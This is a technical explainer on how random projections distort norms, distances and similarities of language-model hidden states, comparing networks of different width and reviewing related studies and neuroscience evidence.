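Projecting both networks with the same matrix makes their states comparable if their original axes already match. This is reasonable to assume for two checkpoints from the same training run, or for a model and a lightly fine-tuned version. The difference between the projected states is then the projection of the true difference, and its squared length has the usual 8.8% error. Independent matrices would make this comparison invalid, so a study of checkpoints should use the same matrix throughout.

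For networks trained separately, a shared matrix preserves a comparison that was already meaningless. In the first section, renumbering two neurons changed a hidden state from (3, 4) to (4, 3) without changing what the network computes. Projecting both versions with the signs (+, −) gives −1 and 1, opposite values for the same state. In larger networks with unrelated axes, the cosine between the original states is random, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 at width 4,096. The projection estimates that cosine with an error of 0.0625.

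When the widths differ, reusing the seed does not align the networks. Its effect depends on how the software fills the two matrices, which have different shapes. If it fills them row by row from one stream of random numbers, the 768 × 256 matrix equals the first 768 rows of the 4,096 × 256 matrix. This is equivalent to padding the shorter state with zeros and projecting both states with the larger matrix, which pairs neurons by their index. If the software fills the matrices column by column, they match only in part of their first columns, and the two projections behave almost as if they were independent.

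### Why quantities within each network are comparable

A network's hidden states for n tokens form the rows of a matrix X, whose Gram matrix is XXᵀ. Each column of XR contains one number per token. If R is a Gaussian projection, these n numbers are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance XXᵀ/k, and the k columns are independent, so the distribution of the projected states over seeds depends only on the Gram matrix and k. Two networks with the same Gram matrix therefore produce projected states with the same distribution, even if their widths and axes differ.

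An analyst can compare any quantity that each network's Gram matrix determines. The diagonal contains the squared norms, which combine with the other entries to give the distances and cosines. After centring, the nonzero eigenvalues divided by n, the number of items, are the variances along the principal directions, known as the spectrum. Neither Gram matrix contains the inner product between a vector in one network and a vector in the other, so two separate projections can't preserve it.

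The errors from the previous two sections still apply. Suppose two tokens have a true cosine of 0.9 in one network and 0.5 in the other. At k = 256 the errors are about 0.012 and 0.047, so the difference of 0.4 is clear. If the true cosines are 0.1 and 0, the error in their difference is about 0.09, almost as large as the difference itself, so the projections can't reliably show that the cosines differ.

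The comparison also requires that both networks be given the same items. Language models have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so a word that is one token for one model may be three for another. An analyst has to match words or positions in the text before comparing Gram matrices.

### How width affects the error

The result for Gaussian matrices doesn't hold for orthonormal projections. Their error depends on what fraction of the original dimensions they keep, and a shared k is a larger fraction of a narrow network's dimensions. The table gives the relative error of a squared norm.

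| k | Orthonormal, width 768 | Orthonormal, width 4,096 | Gaussian, either width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16.9% | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| 256 | 7.2% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 512 | 3.6% | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| 768 | 0% | 4.6% | 5.1% |

This can create an apparent difference between models where none exists. If every hidden state in both models had the same squared norm, then after an orthonormal projection to k = 256 dimensions, the squared norms would vary by about 7.2% across tokens in the narrower model and 8.6% in the wider one. The wider model would appear to have about 19% more variation, even though all the variation in both models is projection error. The gap is small at k = 64 and grows as k approaches the narrower model's width.

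A Gaussian projection has a slightly larger error than an orthonormal one, but the error is the same for both models, so it is safer for statistics that are sensitive to noise. The orthonormal projection is preferable for a single norm or distance because it is more accurate, and an analyst can calculate each model's error from d and k and allow for the difference.

Random-sign matrices have almost the same error at both widths when the squared length is spread over many neurons. But if one neuron accounts for half of the squared length, the error at k = 256 falls from 8.8% to about 7.7%. A model with massive activations could therefore appear less noisy than one without them, even at the same width.

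### Differences in activation scale

Projection preserves differences in scale between networks, including those that come only from width. If a typical activation has size 1 in two models of widths 768 and 4,096, the squared norms of their hidden states are about 768 and 4,096. Many language models also divide their hidden states by the root mean square of the activations before each block of layers, which sets the squared norm to exactly the width, d, before any learned rescaling. At that point in the network, a fivefold difference in squared norm shows only that one model is wider.

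Dividing squared norms by the width gives the mean squared activation, which is still higher in models with generally larger activations. Dividing by each network's mean squared norm removes this overall scale but keeps the relative sizes of its tokens' hidden states. Scaling every hidden state to length 1 removes those size differences too, leaving only directions. The choice depends on which differences the analyst wants to study. The divisor is best computed from the original states, where it has no projection error.

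A few massive activations can make the mean squared norm a poor divisor. If one token in a hundred has a norm 1,000 times that of the others, the mean squared norm is about 10,000 times the squared norm of an ordinary token. Dividing by it would make this model's ordinary tokens look tiny next to those of a model without massive activations. Dividing by the median squared norm avoids this problem.

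### LOCKR: the same input size for separate detectors

Some uses of a shared dimension need no alignment. Zhao and colleagues project hidden states from two language models, DiffusionGemma and LLaDA-2, to 128 coordinates so that they can use the same detector design for both. They train a separate detector for each of five combinations of model and mathematics dataset, and do not report applying a detector trained on one model to the other.

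Each detector first multiplies the projected vectors by a learned matrix, so it can find the useful combinations of coordinates for its own model. Zhao and colleagues also standardize each input using the mean and standard deviation of the training data, which removes differences in scale. A detector moved to the other model would receive coordinates unrelated to those it had learned from, so we should expect it to perform at about chance.

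The choice of projection matrices also determines which states can be compared within one model. All four recorded moments of a layer use the same matrix, so the projection preserves how that layer's states change while the model revises its draft. In models of this kind, each layer adds its output to a running hidden state, so the layers share axes before projection, but they lose this alignment because each layer is projected with a different matrix. The detector still applies the same learned input matrix to the vectors from all four layers. Using a single projection matrix would have kept the layers' axes aligned, but the paper does not test whether this improves detection.

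The detectors did find useful information in the projected states. Zhao and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. The detectors' AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84 in the five settings, where guessing would give 0.5. Classifiers that used 18 statistics of the model's output, such as its confidence, reached 0.54 to 0.65. AUROC can be compared between the two models because each value is calculated within one model. The experiment does not show how much information the projection lost, because it includes no detector trained on the original states and no other value of k.

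### ABLE: coordinates that match before projection

*ABLE* compares language models by the distances between them, so it needs coordinates with the same meaning in every model. It constructs them before applying the random projection:

1. Every model reads the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of six benchmarks.
2. For each token in a question and each answer option, the method takes the inner product of two vectors. One is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The other is the gradient of the option's log-probability with respect to that embedding. The result is an attribution, an estimate of how much the token contributed to the option's score.
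3. The method divides each token's attribution equally among its characters, then adds up the characters of each word. This makes models with different tokenizers comparable.
4. Each model now has a list of roughly 100,000 numbers, one for each combination of a word and an answer option.
5. A single Gaussian matrix projects every model's list to 256 coordinates.

Step 2 removes the dependence on width, because an inner product is a single number however many coordinates the embedding has. Each position in the list then refers to the same word and option in every model. Projecting all the lists with the same matrix preserves the differences between them, as it does for checkpoints with matching axes.

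Here the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma applies to distances between models rather than tokens. *ABLE* covers 239 models, which form 28,441 pairs. One random projection to k = 256 dimensions has a 99% chance of keeping all their squared distances within about 50% of the original values, based on the exact chi-square distribution and a union bound. The typical error of a single squared distance is again 8.8%.

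An experiment with merged models suggests that the distances are meaningful. It used 25 models, each made by combining in different proportions the weights of three models with the same architecture. The three were the base version of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version. The squared distance between the weights of the base model and Vicuna was about a quarter of that between the base and chat models. Vicuna was also much closer than the chat model to the base model in the attribution space. Models with similar weights generally remained neighbours in that space, although the regular grid of weight combinations became distorted.

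In a second test, a classifier had to decide whether two models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. A third of the 135 pairs were related, so calling every pair unrelated would give about 67% accuracy. Over five random splits, *ABLE* averaged 86.7%, and the strongest competing method, which describes the geometry of each model's document embeddings, averaged 81.5%. Each split had only about 27 test pairs, so *ABLE*'s lead is less than two pairs per split. The competing method had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.911 against 0.906.

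The researchers used the same task to test seven projection dimensions from 4 to 1,024. Performance was poor at k = 4, improved as k increased and levelled off around 256. It levelled off even though going from 256 to 1,024 dimensions halves the typical error of a squared distance, so projection error probably no longer limited the classifier. However, the test sets were small enough that they could have hidden a modest improvement. The researchers chose k = 256 based on these results, so the reported accuracy may be slightly optimistic. Scaling each model's list to length 1 before projection generally improved performance.

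This method describes how models respond to the words of a question but reveals little about their hidden states at a particular layer. According to the paper, similar training data or objectives can also make unrelated models look alike, so a small distance does not prove that one model derives from another.

### Similarity scores that accept any width

An analyst who wants to compare the hidden states themselves doesn't necessarily need a shared dimension. CKA, the Gram-matrix similarity from the previous section, accepts networks of any width. For 10,000 tokens, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, but we can calculate the same score without constructing it. If X and Y contain the centred states of the two networks, then

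CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The largest of these three matrices is 4,096 × 4,096, with 16.8 million entries. A program can add up all three while the networks read the tokens, so it doesn't have to store the hidden states.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, also compares items within each network first. It calculates the distance between every pair of items, then correlates the two networks' lists of distances. The 10,000 tokens give 49,995,000 distances per network, so analysts often use a smaller sample.

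For normally distributed data and independent Gaussian projections, projecting the states before calculating the score lowers RSA and CKA scores by about the same factor, 0.83 in the running example. Calculating either score from the original states avoids this loss. But with stored projections, an analyst can add another network later without running the earlier ones again.

CKA and ordinary RSA summarize the whole collection of tokens in one number. They do not identify which tokens two models represent differently or translate a direction from one model to the other. A variant of RSA can compare individual tokens by correlating a token's distances to all the other tokens in one network with its distances in the other network.

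### Learned linear maps

A learned map can translate one network's states into the other's coordinates. The usual method is least squares, which finds the matrix W that makes XW as close as possible to Y, where X and Y contain the two networks' states for the same tokens. Mapping from width 768 to 4,096 requires about 3.1 million weights. The result depends on the tokens used to fit it, and generally differs depending on which network is mapped to the other.

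A flexible map can also appear to align unrelated networks. If we predict one network's states from 4,096 unrelated coordinates, least squares will explain about 41% of the variance in the 10,000 tokens used for fitting, because 4,096/10,000 ≈ 0.41. The analyst therefore has to test the map on tokens that weren't used for fitting. Projecting both networks to 256 coordinates first reduces this false agreement to about 2.6% and the number of weights in the map to 65,536.

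Learning a map after projection can recover the correspondence that the random matrices did not provide, if the projections kept enough information. Suppose one network is a rotated copy of the other. If the states lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, 256 random coordinates determine them, and a linear map can match the projections exactly. If the states vary equally in all d directions, the best linear map between two independent k-dimensional projections explains only about k/d of the variance, so a perfect copy could look like a poor match.

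Restricting the map to rotations makes it harder to fit accidental patterns, but it introduces another error with Gaussian projections. Each network has its own random matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. A rotation can't undo this stretching, so even two exact copies of a network would not match perfectly.

### Coordinates defined by shared prompts

Another approach describes each hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, called anchors. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use 300 anchor prompts from 15 benchmark scenarios. They record the last token's hidden state for each prompt at one layer of a model and subtract the average anchor state. The coordinates of any other centred state are its cosines with these 300 anchors. Coordinate 17 is then the similarity to anchor 17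 in every model, regardless of width. Each cosine compares two states from the same network, so rotating that network's axes does not change it.

Kim and Han tested the method on five models with widths from 3,584 to 5,120. They compared directions for ten contrasts, such as harmful versus harmless requests. Each direction was the difference between the average states of 100 prompts of one kind and 100 of the other. The table gives average cosines between models' directions in anchor coordinates, for four of the contrasts and for all ten together.

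| Contrast | Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Between Gemma and those four |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Harmful or harmless request | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| Average of all ten | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The average of 0.79 is strong agreement, but the 300 anchors don't provide 300 independent coordinates, because many prompts resemble one another. If the anchor states have an effective rank of 50 in both models and the same Gram matrix, the cosine between two random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.06 for independent coordinates. The average is far above 0.14, but a value of 0.19 for one contrast would not be. The reported cosines are also probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that gave the highest similarity between models.

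The test on an unseen model is stronger evidence. A classifier was trained on the anchor coordinates of four models to identify which of the ten contrasts a prompt came from, then applied to the fifth model. Independent random projections do not allow this kind of transfer. Accuracy averaged 0.83 when the unseen model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, but was only 0.16 when it was Gemma. Guessing would give 0.10. The choice of layers does not explain the overall result, since taking every model's layer at five eighths of its depth gave an average accuracy of 0.74 over all five models, compared with 0.70 for the selected layers.

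Most of the contrasts use prompts from different datasets, which makes this classification task easier. A classifier can distinguish a school mathematics problem from a film review without detecting any behaviour of the model. Separating the two sides of one contrast is harder when both come from the same dataset. For the four models other than Gemma, the average AUROC was 0.95 for harmful versus harmless requests, 0.88 for positive versus negative sentiment, and 0.77 for anger versus joy.

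Anchor coordinates also let researchers transfer a direction to a new model. Kim and Han averaged the harmful-request direction over four models, converted it to Mistral's coordinates using only the anchor states, and added multiples of it to Mistral's hidden states. Going from a multiple of −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate from 64% to 86%. A direction calculated from Mistral's own labelled prompts raised it from 58% to 89%, while a random direction raised it only from 79% to 82%.

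The method requires running every model on the anchors and storing the resulting hidden states. It also ignores any part of a state that is perpendicular to all the centred anchors, which span at most 299 dimensions. The number of anchors mattered little in these tests. With Mistral as the unseen model, accuracy was 0.832 with 75 anchors and 0.843 with 600. The poor results for Gemma show that defining coordinates the same way does not guarantee that two models organize their states the same way. Kim and Han do not establish whether Gemma represents these contrasts differently or whether a few dominant directions distort its cosines.

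An analyst can compare two networks token by token from stored random projections if the projected items include a set of anchor prompts, chosen before the original states are discarded. Each network must use the same matrix for its anchors and its other tokens, but the two networks' matrices can be independent. At k = 256, each anchor cosine near zero has a standard error of 0.0625. If the true cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.14, as they would for normally distributed states with an effective rank of 50, the correlation between two identical networks' anchor coordinates would be about 0.83 instead of 1.

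## What tests on trained networks show

In experiments on trained networks, the measured errors are generally close to those the formulas predict, even though real data need not follow the normal distribution that some of the formulas assume. One apparent exception is that classifiers can label single items almost as accurately from 64 projected coordinates as from the original 768.

### How distances shrink in ten language models

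*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* tested ten random 128-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 Small. On average, they kept a fraction of the squared length 1.4% above the expected k/d. Oskin found an effective rank near 10 in the middle layers of models of the same width. If the effective rank is similar here, the mean of ten draws should have an error of about 1.1%, and the result agrees with the theory.

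The same paper measured distances in ten models with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters and widths from 768 to 5,120. It measured how far the middle-layer hidden state after the correct next token of a text was from the closest hidden state that a different next token would produce. It then projected the states to 128 dimensions and measured this distance again, taking the median over 500 texts. The distance should shrink to √(k/d) of its original size, where k is 128 and d is the model's width. This fraction is 0.41 at width 768 and 0.16 at width 5,120. A straight line fitted to the ten measured fractions against √(k/d) had a slope of 0.93 and explained 93% of their variance.

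These projections used the 128 directions in which small changes to the hidden state most affect the model's loss, rather than random directions. These directions, estimated from gradients, give the same result as random ones only if the differences between hidden states are no larger along them than along others. In TinyLlama-1.1B the two kinds of projection agreed to four decimal places. In Phi-2 the gradient directions kept 0.257 of the distance and random ones 0.214, where √(k/d) is 0.224.

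In the three largest models, the gradient directions were close to arbitrary. They were estimated from only 200 texts and accounted for 5% to 7% of the squared gradient length on new texts, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. It is therefore not surprising that distances in these models shrank roughly as they would under a random projection.

For GPT-2 Small, the paper repeated the measurement at four values of k:

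| k | Predicted fraction √(k/d) | Measured fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.204 | 0.181 |
| 64 | 0.289 | 0.274 |
| 128 | 0.408 | 0.395 |
| 256 | 0.577 | 0.551 |

All four measurements are 3% to 11% too low. Some shortfall is expected, because choosing the closest alternative again after projection favours tokens whose distances happened to shrink, and the token chosen may not be the one that was closest before. An analyst who looks for the nearest neighbour in projected data will underestimate its distance for the same reason.

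This experiment tests the average shrinkage, and therefore the scaling factor √(d/k) needed to compare networks of different width. A median over 500 texts does not show how much the individual fractions vary, so the experiment does not test the error for a single pair of hidden states.

### Ranking layers from 64 dimensions

A population statistic can be biased and still rank layers correctly. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* uses such a ranking to choose which layer's hidden states a diffusion model should reconstruct. The diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in small steps, replaces the lower layers of the language model, and the remaining layers continue as usual. The researchers score each layer using hidden states projected to 64 dimensions, so they don't have to train a diffusion model for each one.

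The score combines three population statistics:

- Local compactness is high when the nearest neighbours of a typical state vary little in every direction.
- Global stiffness is high when states tend to differ in directions of low variance.
- Effective rank, which the paper defines as the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, counts against a layer.

The researchers take the logarithm of each statistic, standardize the logarithms across layers, and add the results. Standardizing removes any factor that all layers share, including the scaling factor that the projection omits.

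Projection changes the statistics considerably. If 50 directions share the variance equally, this version of effective rank is 50, but it falls to about 15 after a Gaussian projection to 64 dimensions. With 1,000 equal directions, it falls from 1,000 to about 41. Projection therefore preserves the order but shrinks a twentyfold difference to less than threefold. Local compactness is more doubtful because it depends on each state's nearest neighbours, which projection often replaces with other states.

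The paper tested the ranking on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. For each layer, the researchers briefly trained a diffusion model and recorded its loss. Layers with higher scores tended to have lower losses, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen. The score selected layer 3 in Llama and layer 2 in Qwen, but layer 1 had the lowest loss in both.

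Much of this agreement comes from depth, because early layers are easier to reconstruct. Adding the score to a prediction based on depth alone reduced the prediction error for held-out layers by 28% in Llama but only 5% in Qwen. In Qwen, CKA (the Gram-matrix similarity from the earlier sections) predicted the loss slightly better than the score did.

After full training, Llama had a perplexity of 136 with the selected layer, 166 with layer 1 and 176 with the layer that had done worst in the short runs. Qwen's values were 144, 140 and 187. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. These results support using the score to choose a layer. They don't show that the score's three components keep the same values after projection. They also provide no evidence about comparisons across widths, because both models have width 4,096.

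### The ratio of two singular values

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* measures projection error more directly, although it projects changes in weights rather than hidden states. The researcher saved a network's parameters every 200 training steps and subtracted each saved version from the next. Ten successive differences, or updates, form the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the updates' Gram matrix, describe how strongly the updates move along each of their principal directions. The paper measures the error in the ratio of two neighbouring singular values.

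One network, which learned to write simple stories, had 51 million parameters by the paper's count, but the projected vectors had about 163 million entries. The paper does not explain the difference. The researcher computed the exact ratio of the second singular value to the third from the full updates and compared it with the ratio after Gaussian projection, using three seeds at each of five values of k.

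We can predict this error from the chi-square law if the two singular values are well separated. Each squared singular value behaves like the squared length of one vector, with a relative error of √(2/k). Taking the square root halves the relative error to 1/√(2k). The errors in the two singular values are nearly independent, so the relative error in their ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√k. The paper reports the mean absolute error, which for a normal distribution is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.8/√k.

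| k | Measured mean error | Predicted mean error | Largest measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6% | 11.3% | 22.4% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 8.0% | 20.2% |
| 200 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 17.0% |
| 500 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.4% |

The agreement is close, even though the projection reduced vectors of 163 million numbers to as few as 50. This is good evidence that the error depends on k rather than on the length of the original vectors.

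Like the difference between group means, a singular value belongs to one direction, so computing it from several items does not reduce its error. The paper recommends a k of ten times the number of updates and claims that the ratio is then accurate to within 10%. At k = 100, the mean error was within 10%, but the largest was 20%. The predicted error depends on k but not on the number of updates, so an analyst should choose k for the precision the comparison needs.

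The second network, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, required much higher precision. For this network, the paper used the ratio of the third singular value to the fourth, which averaged only about 1.08. A ratio of 1 means there is no gap between the two values. The mean error was 5.7% at k = 100 and 3.1% at k = 500. An error of 5.7% is about 0.06, or three quarters of the average excess over 1. In the smaller network, the ratio averaged 1.36, so an error of 7.4% was about 0.10, or just over a quarter of the excess.

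Projection also creates gaps between singular values that were equal before it. Ten perpendicular updates of the same length have ten equal singular values, so every ratio is 1. After a Gaussian projection to 100 dimensions, neighbouring singular values would differ by about 6% on average, and the largest gap would be wider. With 500 dimensions, the average difference would be nearly 3%. A ratio of 1.08 in 100 dimensions is therefore weak evidence of a real gap.

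These figures may overstate the problem for an analyst who follows the ratio during training. If the same matrix projects every update, part of the error may be similar from one moment to the next, leaving the ratio's rises and falls visible. The paper compares the projected ratios with the exact ones but does not report whether they follow the network's validation loss equally well.

### Putting a projected state back into the network

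The population average in GPT-2 Small was accurate to 1.4% at k = 128, but the model could not use individual states after the same kind of projection. In another experiment in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, the researchers replaced a middle-layer hidden state with its projection onto a subspace. The result still had 768 coordinates but lacked everything outside the subspace. They then ran the remaining layers and checked whether the most likely next token changed.

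| k | Same next token, random subspace | Same next token, gradient directions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| 128 | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| 256 | 1.0% | 31.2% |

At k = 256, projecting onto a random subspace keeps a third of the squared length on average, but the prediction stayed the same in only 1% of cases. GPT-2 Medium gave similar results, with the prediction staying the same in 1.2% of cases at k = 64 and 1.0% at k = 256.

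The experiment does not prove that the projected state has lost the information needed for the prediction. The later layers learned to process ordinary hidden states and cannot adapt to a state that is much shorter and lacks most of its directions. A separate classifier trained on projected states does not have this problem.

### Classification with few coordinates

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, trained such classifiers for three networks. BERT, a language model, classified pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. ViT and ResNet-50, both image models, each sorted images into 100 classes.

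The researchers trained each network on its task and then froze it. They took the features from the last layer before the classifier, multiplied them by a fixed Gaussian matrix and trained a new linear classifier on the result. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier with the same settings on the full features.

| Network | Width | Full width | k = 256 | k = 128 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
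| BERT | 768 | 83.74% | 83.79% | 83.79% | 83.64% |
| ViT | 768 | 94.02% | 93.98% | 93.90% | 93.28% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 82.40% | 80.89% | 80.19% | not tested |

At k = 64, BERT lost 0.10 percentage points and ViT lost 0.74. ResNet-50 lost 2.21 points at k = 128, although the paper's abstract describes the loss across all three networks as around 1%.

The randomness of the projection explains only part of ResNet-50's loss in accuracy. With PCA in place of the random matrix, accuracy at k = 128 was 81.21%, about one point higher than with random directions. But even with 1,024 PCA dimensions, accuracy was about a point below that of the full features. Discarding the half of the directions with the least variance should have little effect on accuracy, so this part of the loss may come from how the researchers trained the classifiers.

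BERT's accuracy rose by 0.19 points at k = 512. Chance is a simpler explanation than Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov's suggestion that the projection filtered out noise, since a random matrix does not separate noise from useful information. The test set has roughly 10,000 examples, which gives each accuracy a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and the paper used only one seed. Any linear classifier on the projected features is also equivalent to one on the full features, because applying weights w to hR gives the same scores as applying Rw to h. Any real gain would therefore have to come from easier training or less overfitting.

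### Why a wide margin protects a label

These results are consistent with the large single-item errors calculated earlier. A class label is also a single-item measurement, but it changes only when the error moves the item across the boundary between two classes.

Suppose a classifier assigns each item to the class with the nearer mean, and the squared distance between the means of classes A and B is 200. One item has a squared distance of 100 from the mean of A and 300 from the mean of B. The difference between these squared distances, 200, equals an inner product, so we can calculate its error with the formula given earlier. At k = 64 the standard deviation is 50, a quarter of the difference, so the projection almost never changes this item's label.

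A second item has squared distances of 100 and 110. The difference is 10, and the standard deviation of the projected difference is about 26 at k = 64. The projection would therefore assign this item to the wrong class for about 35% of seeds at k = 64 and about 22% at k = 256. The same matrix can preserve nearly every label in a collection of mostly well-separated items but be unreliable for the few items close to a boundary. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov cite Arriaga and Vempala's proof of the general point that, if a linear boundary separates two classes by a sufficient margin, a projection to enough dimensions is likely to keep them separable.

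Training had already taught the networks to separate these classes by wide margins, and the projection was applied to the layer where the separation is greatest. Earlier research cited in the paper found that, as training continues, the features of each class cluster around their mean and the means move far apart. BERT's task also has only three classes, whose means lie in a plane, so 64 coordinates are ample. The two image models may have lost more accuracy because 100 classes have more boundaries to preserve.

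The trained classifier has another advantage over the nearest-mean rule in the example because it learns from many labelled examples which combinations of the projected coordinates are useful. It can therefore partly correct for the distortions of its particular projection matrix. Distances and cosines computed directly from projected states don't include this correction.

The results do not justify interpreting small differences between hidden states after projection. No training objective separates two arbitrary tokens whose cosines with a third are 0.05 and 0.10, and projecting to k = 64 dimensions gives each cosine an error of about 0.12, which is larger than the difference between them. The experiment used only final features, so it also provides little evidence about the middle layers of a language model. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov caution that tasks with very many possible outputs,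 such as predicting the next word, may need more dimensions.

Even the labels may be less stable than the accuracies suggest, because accuracy is an average over many items. The two BERT classifiers, with accuracies of 83.74% and 83.64%, would disagree on about a third of the test set if they made their errors on completely different examples. The true disagreement is probably much smaller, but the paper does not report it. In the paper's two-dimensional plots, the classes remain separate and neighbourhoods look undisturbed. But such plots also distort distances, so they can't replace a count of how many nearest neighbours stayed the same.

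### What each check detects

The studies differ in how they check for projection error, and no single check detects every kind.

| Check | What it can detect | Use in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds | Random error from one draw of the matrix | Three seeds in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, one in Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov |
| Several values of k | Random error and bias that shrink as k grows | Five values in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, four for each network in Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov |
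| Comparison with full width | Total projection error for the items tested | Both studies |
| New samples of tokens | Sampling error | Thirty samples for each model in *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* |
| Random vectors in place of projected ones | A test that any vectors would pass | Not reported in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* or Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov |

Using several seeds shows how much a result depends on the random matrix drawn, but it cannot reveal a bias that every draw shares, such as underestimating effective rank. Resampling tokens doesn't reveal such a bias either. In *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?*, the rank correlation for Llama varied by only 0.007 across thirty samples, so 500 examples are enough for a stable score. But if every sample uses the same matrix, the projection error also stays almost the same.

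Changing k can reveal the bias. An effective rank of 50 is measured as about 28 at k = 64 and 42 at k = 256. An analyst can estimate the true value from these two measurements, because 1/r′ rises in nearly a straight line with 1/k, and extending the line to 1/k = 0 gives 1/50. Getting both measurements doesn't require running the network again, because the first 64 coordinates of a stored Gaussian projection with k = 256, multiplied by 2 to correct the scale, are themselves a Gaussian projection with k = 64.

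A result that stops changing as k increases is reassuring only if the measurement is precise enough to detect a change. The test sets in *ABLE*, for instance, may have been too small to detect a modest gain above k = 256.

Comparing projected values with full-width values is the most informative check because it measures both bias and random error. A researcher could keep the full hidden states of a few hundred tokens and compare their norms, distances and cosines with the projected values before discarding the other full states. The comparison should use the same quantity as the final analysis, because classification accuracy at full width, for example, does not measure the error in a cosine.

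The last check in the table, suggested by Sao's replacement map, is to replace the projected vectors with random ones of the same average length and repeat the analysis. If the random vectors also pass, the test was too weak. The classifiers of Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov don't need this check, since random vectors would clearly fail, with an accuracy of about a third on BERT's task and 1% on ViT's. The check would have been more useful for GPT-2 in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, where unrelated vectors of equal length would produce gaps of about 6% at k = 100, close to the 8% gap the paper reports at full width.

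None of these studies directly compares the errors of single items and population averages in networks of different width. GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B, with widths of 768 and 4,096, would suit such a test. A researcher could give both models the same texts, project their hidden states to 256 dimensions with 50 random Gaussian matrices per model, and measure how much each result varies between matrices. If the formulas hold, the squared norm of a single token should vary by 8.8% in both models, and the total variance by about 1.25% in a model with an effective rank of 50. Fifty matrices would be enough to estimate each of these errors to within about a tenth of its value.

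## Evidence from brain recordings and optimisation problems

The brain systems that control movement contain many millions of neurons, but an experiment usually records only a few hundred. If we write the firing rates of all the neurons as one vector, like the hidden state of a network, the recording keeps only a few hundred of its coordinates. Neuroscientists have used the theory of random projections to work out when the distances between recorded vectors still reflect the distances between the full ones.

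### When recording neurons resembles a random projection

Each coordinate of a Gaussian projection combines all the original activations, whereas recording a neuron gives only that neuron's activation. Recording a subset of neurons is equivalent to a random projection if the activity is randomly oriented relative to the single-neuron axes. Randomly rotating the data and keeping the first 256 coordinates has the same effect as projecting the unrotated data onto a random 256-dimensional subspace.

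We can calculate what happens when the orientation is not random. Let u be the difference between two activity vectors, scaled to length 1, in a brain area with d neurons. Suppose we record k neurons chosen at random and multiply the squared length of the recorded part by d/k. The result is correct on average, and when k is far below d its relative variance is about

(dΣuᵢ⁴ − 1)/k.

When the difference has a random orientation, dΣuᵢ⁴ is about 3, which gives the same 2/k as a Gaussian projection. The value of dΣuᵢ⁴ is larger when fewer neurons account for the difference.

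| Where the squared difference lies | Error of a squared distance at k = 256 |
|---|---|
| Equally in all neurons | 0% |
| Random orientation | 8.8% |
| Equally in 10% of the neurons | 19% |
| Equally in 1% of the neurons | 62% |

A Gaussian projection would have an error of 8.8% in every row. In the last row, a recording of 256 neurons contains on average fewer than three of the neurons that matter.

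For the same reason, a random choice of neurons is a poor substitute for a seeded random projection in a language model. Suppose one of 4,096 neurons accounts for half the squared length of a hidden state. A random choice of 256 neurons misses that neuron 94% of the time, and the rescaled squared length is then about half the true value. The other 6% of the time, the choice includes that neuron and the rescaled squared length is about 8.5 times the true value.

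### How many neurons are enough

In many experiments, from studies of smell in insects to studies of movement in monkeys, a few principal directions capture much of the variance in the activity of hundreds of recorded neurons. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) argues that this happens because the tasks are simple and neural activity varies smoothly with the task, so only a few distinct patterns can occur.

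They measure this with the neuronal task complexity (NTC), which is roughly the range of each task parameter divided by the change needed to make the activity substantially different, multiplied over all the parameters. A monkey reaching in various directions has two parameters, the angle of the reach and the time since it began. If the activity changes substantially with every 90° of angle and every 200 milliseconds of a one-second reach, the NTC is about 4 × 5 = 20. Gao and Ganguli derive that the dimensionality of the data cannot exceed the NTC. If the activity is also randomly oriented, the number of neurons needed to preserve its geometry is proportional to

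p × ln(NTC),

where p is the number of task parameters. Doubling the duration of the reach would double the NTC but raise the required number of neurons by less than a quarter. The total number of neurons in the brain area doesn't appear in the formula.

The dependence on the allowed error ε is less clear. Gao and Ganguli give a factor of 1/ε, while their later work with Lahiri gives 1/ε², which agrees with the chi-square law. For the reaching example with ε = 0.2, the first factor gives 30 neurons and the second gives 150. Gao and Ganguli report that recordings from monkey motor cortex confirmed the logarithmic dependence on the NTC.

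### Projecting curves and curved surfaces

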